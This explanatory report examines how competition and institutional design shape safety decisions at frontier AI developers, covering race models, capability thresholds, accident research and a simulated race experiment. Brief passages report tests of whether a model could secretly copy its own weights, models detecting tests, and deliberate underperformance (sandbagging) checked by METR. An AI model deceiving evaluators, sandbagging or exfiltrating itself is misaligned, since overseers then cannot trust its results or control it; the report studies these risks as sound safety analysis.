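# How competition and institutional design shape high-stakes decisions at frontier AI developers

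## What frontier AI developers decide, and what they do not know when they decide

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a few such companies exist, most of them in the United States and China. Their leaders decide whether to build, use, sell or stop systems that could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They must choose before the available evidence can show how capable or dangerous a system is, and with competitors weeks or months behind them.

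Two bodies of research help explain how such decisions go wrong. Economists study how rivalry affects a firm's spending on safety and quality. Sociologists and accident investigators study how organisations handle warnings, and many of the organisations they study had no close rival. The two explanations call for different remedies, since slowing the race between developers would do little for a company where engineers' warnings do not reach the people making decisions.

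### The developers and the size of their leads

The three leading developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also train large models in the United States. Chinese developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba are somewhat behind and often publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which lets anyone with enough hardware run the models.

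Leads among frontier models used to last longer. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the three-point gap amounts to less than three months of progress.

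The same thing happened the following month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174. By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places the two together at the top of the index. Their prices also match, at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends in and $40 per million that the model produces (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026; Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

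A company that believes it is ahead by a point or two may not be, because rankings depend partly on the test and reported scores for a single model vary. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the Epoch index, three fewer than Mantell and Stewart give it.

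Models with public weights are further behind, at least in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart report that the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores about as well as the leading closed models did six to seven months earlier, though they warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

### Four recurring decisions

A frontier developer first decides to train a model, committing computing power before anyone can list what the model will be able to do. It then decides whether its own staff may use the model. This choice gets less public attention than a product launch, but staff often use a new model for the company's coding and research, with access to internal systems, well before any customer sees it. In February 2026 Anthropic for the first time kept a model, Claude Mythos Preview, off its internal tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks, including a test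 of whether the model could secretly copy its own weights out of the company.

When developers release a model, they usually also decide who can use it, when, and with what safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block or weaken its answers on dangerous topics in biology and cybersecurity. It offers the less restricted Mythos only to organisations it has vetted, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before releasing it to the public.

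The fourth decision is whether to stop a training run, withdraw a model or close off access to it. A company does not always make this choice alone. Anthropic's Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, and the company restored it to a set of US organisations only after the US government lifted export controls and approved the move. A voluntary halt is harder because rivals keep working in the meantime. Race dynamics, in which each competitor's speed gives the others a reason to go faster or spend less on safety, affect all four decisions.

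### Four kinds of ignorance

Of the unknowns developers face, researchers have studied model capabilities the most. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. The testers may have written poor instructions, supplied the wrong tools or allowed too little time, and a more patient user may succeed with the same model a month later. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt per task and no human help. None reliably met Epoch's standard, but the test did not measure how the same models would perform with five attempts and a colleague to correct them.

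A model may also underperform on purpose, or behave differently because it detects a test. Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview's internal workings and, in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had to rule out deliberate underperformance before it could trust its results. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), a second AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning for this purpose, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model. METR's confidence in its results therefore depended partly on information from the company it was assessing.

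These difficulties are growing. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. By March 2026, METR had few tasks left that were hard for the strongest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer could hardly base a safety decision on an estimate this imprecise.

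METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. Its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the work that matters most for AI research has no answer key. In one new exercise, models designed tests of AI ability for METR's staff to grade. The staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is some evidence of a weakness in the models' judgement, but the exercise was small. Human grading also makes it much slower to repeat than an automatic test, which matters when time horizons double every few months.

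Developers have better evidence of how often their safeguards block harmless requests than of how often they miss dangerous ones. The public version of Claude Fable 5 switched to a weaker model when a query looked biologically risky. Many of those queries were harmless, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's testing. A developer can count false alarms, and its customers complain about them. Dangerous requests that pass as harmless leave no similar record, so the developer can measure its misses only on attacks that its own testers think of.

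Developers know still less about their rivals. Public indexes cover public models, but a company may use its strongest systems internally for months before release. In the autumn of 2026, METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk but omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted whatever "could accelerate other AI developers". The motive is reasonable, and the redactions may well slow a competitor down. But they also make it harder for competitors to judge Anthropic's progress, and a company that does not know how far its rivals have got has to plan for the possibility that they are ahead.

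The size of the possible harm is the least certain factor. A developer can measure how many days of work a model saves a biologist, but to estimate the expected number of deaths it would also need to know how many people want to cause a catastrophe, how many of them could obtain materials and laboratory skill, and how well public health services would respond. There is no series of past AI disasters from which to estimate these figures. Most of the loss would also fall on people outside the company. Economists call such a loss an externality. The part of a risk that a company creates for others, and so leaves out of its own calculations, is a hazard externality.

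### The biology threshold and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic had to decide despite these unknowns in November 2026. Like its main rivals, it has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they require. The framework includes capability thresholds, levels of ability at which Anthropic must have stronger safeguards. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. According to the system card for Mythos 5.1, the testing report that accompanies the model, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

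Anthropic already treated its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, and it had expressed doubts about CB-2 for months. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 too.

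Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to complete a task with Mythos 5.2, in a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that a team without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at telling which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

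By one measure the help had nearly doubled, but the resulting plans were still mostly unworkable. People could disagree about how reassuring the low feasibility scores are. Participants also reported serious operational problems, and Anthropic thought some of these might come from the product and its tools rather than the model, so a better set-up might have produced better plans.

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict, thinking it unlikely that so modest an improvement pushed the model past the threshold, but objects to the method. Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then, according to Mowshowitz, decides by feel, without saying what higher number would have changed the answer. The case for "not crossed" rests on the ways in which current models fail. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around those failures and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology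 will catch that day in advance." This argument is strong, because a new tool or a better way of dividing up the work could suddenly remove a weakness in a model that has already passed its tests. Anthropic's release policy partly answers it. The public gets Fable with biology safeguards whatever the verdict on CB-2, so a mistaken verdict would leave the protection weaker than the framework requires but would not remove it.

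### Young companies that apply their own rules

In this case one company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the outcome. It had also recently reworded the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that the August 2026 version covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and so omits other ways a model might help produce a novel biological weapon.

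A dispute over AI research shows the same arrangement in a harder case. Anthropic's framework sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the overall pace of capabilities progress, compared with the pace before AI contributed much. The company's stock-market filing says it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's public report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text. Mowshowitz, who also thinks Anthropic should have declared the threshold met, puts METR's estimate of the research speed-up at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. A central estimate this close to the threshold can support either conclusion, and Anthropic makes the judgment even though its own plans depend on the answer.

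Frontier developers are poorly placed to make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and both went from research groups to product companies within a few years. Google DeepMind belongs to an older company, but one that built its business on search and advertising. Training takes more money and computing power than the younger companies can supply themselves, so OpenAI has relied on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. Google is therefore Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. Nuclear plant operators also have shareholders and deadlines, but they work under a regulator that can refuse them a licence, and they have decades of accidents to learn from.

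### Ideas from the study of accidents

Research on older hazardous industries offers two terms that help describe what happens inside frontier AI developers. Production pressure is pressure from schedules, budgets or rivals that makes safety work look like delay. It can arise without competition, and a government agency with a launch date can feel it as strongly as a firm. Structural secrecy is the way division of labour and hierarchy keep warnings from those who could act on them, even when nobody intends it. For example, an engineer reports a worry to a manager, who condenses it for a committee, and the committee votes having seen only a line about it in a table.

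The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "normal accident" for an accident that should be expected in a complex, tightly coupled system. In a complex system, parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled one, one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will have some serious accidents however careful the staff are, and that adding a safety device can make matters worse because it is another part that may interact with the rest.

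A group of researchers at Berkeley started from the opposite observation, that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations and credit their record to habits such as constant training, close attention to small failures and a willingness to let the most knowledgeable person overrule higher-ranking colleagues. Perrow's followers doubt that such habits are enough in the most complex systems, and the history of nuclear power has become a test case for that disagreement.

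In a study of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a known departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed. Each uneventful flight made the next departure look more ordinary. Mowshowitz's worry about a series of small increases in biological capability, each judged acceptable, resembles this pattern. But the shuttle engineers had a standard to depart from. If Mowshowitz is right that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would count as crossing CB-2, an outsider would struggle to tell that a departure had taken place.

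## The race between developers in economic models and an experiment

Rivalry can lead companies to take risks that all of them would rather avoid, even if their managers hear every warning and weigh it correctly. Economists study this with games, which are models where each player's reward depends on every player's choices. Economists can use these games to learn which assumptions lead to a race and which prevent one, but not to measure how dangerous a real race is, because the numbers in the games are usually invented.

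### Two companies and one prize

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each decides whether to develop its AI system carefully or fast, without knowing the other's choice. The winner takes the whole prize unless a catastrophe happens, which leaves both with nothing. The probability of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 10% if only one is fast and 20% if both are fast. A company that is fast while its rival is careful wins 80% of the time, and if both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win.

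If both are careful, each has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then a 50% chance of winning, so it expects 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5. If both are fast, each expects 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40. If only one is fast, it expects 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, and its careful rival expects 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18.

| A company's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 47.5 | 18 |
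| Company is fast | 72 | 40 |

A company gets a higher payoff from being fast whether its rival is careful (72 against 47.5) or fast (40 against 18). Both companies therefore choose to be fast, and each gets 40 instead of the 47.5 it would have had if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The loss of 7.5 per company understates the total harm, because the probability of catastrophe quadruples and the table leaves out the extra risk to everyone else, known as the hazard externality.

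Now suppose that speed doesn't improve a company's odds of winning. If one company is fast and the other careful, each has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. A company now does better by being careful whether its rival is careful (47.5 compared with 45) or fast (45 compared with 40), so both are careful. The companies are as selfish as before and face the same dangers, so their choice changes only because speed no longer helps them win.

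Whether a company races also depends on its beliefs about risk. Suppose its rival is careful, and it thinks that being the only fast company would bring a catastrophe with probability p. It then expects 80 × (1 − p) from being fast and 47.5 from being careful, so it will race if p is below about 41%. Even a company that is quite worried will therefore race, unless it thinks its own speed would raise the danger from 5% to more than about 41%.

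Even pessimistic companies may race. Suppose both companies put the danger at 50% if one is fast and 70% if both are. Each now does better by being careful if its rival is careful (47.5 against 40), but still does better by being fast if its rival is fast (15 against 10). Two careful companies would stay careful and two fast ones would stay fast, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If one company is optimistic and will race regardless, the pessimistic one does best by racing too.

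*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks, is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing sacrifices safety, that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The game above leaves out this last effect because each company chooses once and cannot react. Real developers can watch each other and change course, and economists disagree about whether that makes a race safer.

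### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), an early formal model of an AI race, suggested that it is dangerous for teams to know about their rivals. In the model, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winning team's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

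A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad for a team as a disaster. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. The paper then solves for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own.

The model covers three states of knowledge. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

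A team with no information about capabilities, even its own, cannot tell whether cutting a corner would change the result, but it knows that doing so would make winning more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. In this example, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team, so a leader ahead by 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster. Close races are the most dangerous, which is a concern because only a few index points separate the top AI models.

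In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but it is not always highest when all capabilities are public. If skill matters less and the teams dislike each other less (µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5), the risk is 50% with no information, 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also found that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because states may discover that their capabilities are close together or far apart.

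Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a model in which two firms can change speed at any time. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race). Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed rate g, slower than a full race. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

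The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace themselves. When the danger of racing, expressed as a constant hazard rate, is below that figure, the firms cannot sustain pacing. When it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between the two values, the firms can sustain either racing or pacing. This middle range, which has a width of (1 − g)β, exists because each firm's progress hurts the other, and it would vanish if β were zero.

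In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the hazard rate is 0.9, which lies between the two limits of 0.5 and 1. Firms that start level and pace forever each earn 0.40 per unit of their initial profit, compared with about 0.345 if they race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns slightly less than 0.340. Both firms prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. The game between two pessimists above has the same structure.

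Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's internal progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With a constant hazard rate of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the reward for breaking a pacing arrangement under their formula is 0.345 if the rival notices at once. The reward rises towards 0.417 as the delay grows, so a long enough delay makes breaking the arrangement more rewarding than pacing, which yields 0.40.

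Delay determines whether firms race only when the danger is in a middle range. Firms race if the danger is low enough, however transparent they are, and can pace if it is high enough, even with secrecy. For the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer, and name METR as an example. METR's October report on Anthropic could only partly serve that purpose because of its redactions.

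The two models disagree about the effect of information because firms can respond to each other only in the later one. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team makes a single choice before the race ends, so no team can reward a cautious rival or respond to a reckless one. Teams learn from the information how tempting it is to cut corners. In the later model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the prospect of that response restrains both. The later model fits AI developers better because they release new systems every few weeks or months and can change their plans. But if a developer came to believe that one last training run would decide the race, it would no longer fear a response, and the older model would describe its position well.

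Watching rivals can also backfire when choices are hard to reverse. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines firms that cannot restart once they stop and that learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. If news travels too slowly, in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news usually helps, but it also reduces what each firm loses by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early. If they trust each other very little, they race until disaster in every equilibrium.

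### The number of competitors

Adding competitors usually makes these races more dangerous. In the example from *Racing to the Precipice* with e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60% when no team knows any team's capability, and from 42% to 67% when every team knows all of them. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

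*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger fraction of them into speed, and the risk that AGI brings doom rises.

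They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that staying out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it might as well join the race and try to win.

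A change to the two-company game shows how this can happen. Suppose each company loses 100 in a catastrophe, whether or not it raced, and two fast companies face a 40% risk. Each expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, so both would be better off if AGI were impossible. But if one withdraws and the other carries on alone with a 30% risk, the company that withdrew expects −0.3 × 100 = −30, so it would have done better to stay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which firms invest as fast as they can despite an expected loss.

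More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI closer, but it raises the risk of doom only in markets above the critical size. In smaller markets it lowers the risk, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed. Dziuda therefore suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A general restriction on computing power could do harm in such a market. Regulators can't make much use of this finding yet, because nobody knows whether a market with three leading developers is above or below the critical size.

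### Putting numbers on the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI companies. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The safety share is fixed at 5%, and each company chooses how much of the rest goes to capabilities.

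At each moment the hazard rate, the danger per month, is

λ = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and k is the danger of each step to a more capable model that nobody yet understands. Both depend on the model's capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. A company that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it spends longer exposed to the danger at that level.

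H is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff. The probability of at least one catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H). If H is 1.39, for example, e^(−H) is 0.25 and P is 75%.

Gan then works out when a company would accept another month of delay. If all the companies followed one rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would accept the delay whenever it reduced H by at least 0.0025, the monthly rate at which they discount future rewards. A racing company demands a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. This threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, discounting contributes 0.0025. Another 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which is the hazard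 externality. The contest for the prize contributes the remaining 0.075.

| How the three companies choose their speed | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| They race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
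| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The rule in the last row cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%, but it nearly halts capability research, which gets only 0.06% of computing power. Takeoff still ends after 69 months only because total computing power in the model doubles every six months. A government that would tolerate only one year of delay could reduce the probability of catastrophe to 47%.

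More safety work also helps less without a limit on speed. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing companies would raise their capability research to 75%, the most the model then allows, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 53.6%. Adding one rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%.

The share of the danger that comes from the contest, rather than from the hazard externality, depends on which one Gan removes first. If the prize first stops depending on speed, the probability falls from 75% to about 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the joint rule. If companies first count all the danger they add, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that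 ignores two-thirds of the danger will respond three times as strongly to any reward for speed as one that counts all of it.

### Assumptions behind Gan's figures

None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months, the 75% and a third target, a 40% probability of catastrophe under strict regulation, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts about advanced AI. Gan also assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to capability research, and sets κ, the value of a head start, so that they choose to do so in the model. Discounting and the externality are too weak to explain such a fast race, so the contest has to explain the rest. The contest's large part in a racing company's demand for safety is therefore mostly a result of how Gan set up the calculation, as the paper acknowledges.

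The calibration also fails for some plausible inputs. If takeoff at full speed would last less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies settle on a 50% research share. A shorter takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so rushing through it reduces exposure more. The AI Futures Project's own model gives median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this period, and some of these fall in the range where the calibration fails. When Gan keeps κ at its original value and shortens takeoff to 12 months or less, companies race even harder and put 95% of their computing power into capability research.

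Gan's division of the blame fails in a different way when the probability of catastrophe is low. At 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the average over both orders drops to 44%. Below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality alone push companies past a 50% research share, so the contest is no longer needed to explain the race. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figure should be higher, but someone who holds the typical researcher's view could reasonably reject Gan's division.

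The most important assumption may be that safety research makes AI safer over time. If it didn't, delay would only add months of exposure to risk, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a joint rule. The companies in Gan's model also ignore the benefits customers lose when better AI arrives later, and the harm a catastrophe does to anyone else. Counting the lost benefits would favour more speed, while counting the harm to others would favour less.

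### Restraint by one company, and open publication

A developer worried about the race can make a unilateral commitment, limiting itself whatever its rivals do. The alternative is a common rule that binds all competitors. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if all three companies had to follow it. Milder limits of 5% or 10% give similar fractions.

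In Gan's model, when companies are nearly level, rivals respond to one company's restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving company keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is comparatively small. Gan's main example lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They find that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In both models, one company's restraint can help, but neither model supports the idea that it can replace a rule for everyone. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, not to slow the race.

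Gan finds one other way to reach the speed that a common rule would produce. If every company immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each company's research would also advance the shared technology for everyone. In the model, a company that sped up progress would then weigh the whole danger against its own gain, which removes the hazard externality.

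Full publication goes much further than the public knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams learn how far ahead their rivals are but cannot use their rivals' discoveries. Those teams still have reason to compete for a narrow lead, whereas full publication eliminates leads. Real companies would publish late and keep some research private, and Gan accepts that either would partly restore the race. Publication would also benefit foreign competitors. The model treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it omits the risk that criminals or terrorists would use the published research. That omission is serious for biology and cybersecurity, where developers now restrict access to their strongest models.

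### How people behave in a simulated race

The models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they play such a race for money. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person running a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did.

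The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race took nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback and kept their earnings from the rounds.

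Under these rules, players have a strong reason to take the maximum risk into account when choosing how to play. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe earns 59 units. A player who always plays Unsafe can expect about 109 units if the maximum risk is 10%, 49 if it is 60%, and 12 if it is 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the data. They predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also predicted that people who took more risk in a separate gambling task would choose Unsafe more often, and the data did not support that either.

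They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs. The clearest was that when two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This held across the different versions of the analysis. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later, but the link was weaker after accounting for how the race had unfolded.

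The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were higher for each step they were behind. This association was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one of the two full analyses and not significant (p = 0.113) in the other. The pattern also depended on the player's last move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates no longer indicate that those who were ahead were more cautious. The authors searched for these effects after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them. They also warn against interpreting the associations as causal, because both players' earlier choices affect each new one.

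In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five players. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play differed greatly in how they responded to rivals, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could state the rules but failed to track the state of the race, so their choices are weak evidence about any kind of strategy.

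The experiment with people cannot show that competition makes anyone less careful, because every pair competed under the same rules. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the same technology without a rival. The experiment also leaves out the hazard externality, since a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in the formal models a catastrophe ruins every company. Participants might have been more careful if their choices had endangered others, or less careful if others had shared the losses. Better evidence on whether rivalry reduces care comes from fields where some people faced competitors and others did not, such as protein science, vehicle testing and hospitals.

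## What competition did to quality in protein science, vehicle testing and hospitals

### Rushed protein structures

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and drug designers use those shapes to find molecules that bind to the proteins. Most structural biologists grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model of the atoms to the pattern the X-rays make. Growing a better crystal and fitting a better model both take time, but the first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second. Each team therefore weighs the quality of its work against the risk that a rival will publish first.

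*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied this choice using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. The archive scores each structure on how detailed the data are, how well the model fits the data and how many of its bond angles are implausible. Scientists can't manipulate these scores, which measure the quality of the work rather than the importance of the protein. Hill and Stein combined the three scores into one index for 20,434 newly solved proteins.

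They expected the most promising proteins to attract the most rivals, because scientists can usually tell in advance which structures will advance their careers. To measure promise, they predicted how often other papers would cite each structure, using only facts known before the work began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. About 6% of the less promising proteins were in a late-stage race, in which a second team had already submitted its structure when the first team's came out. The share was almost 4 percentage points higher for the more promising ones. Teams also finished the more promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, on work that otherwise took about 1.8 years, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

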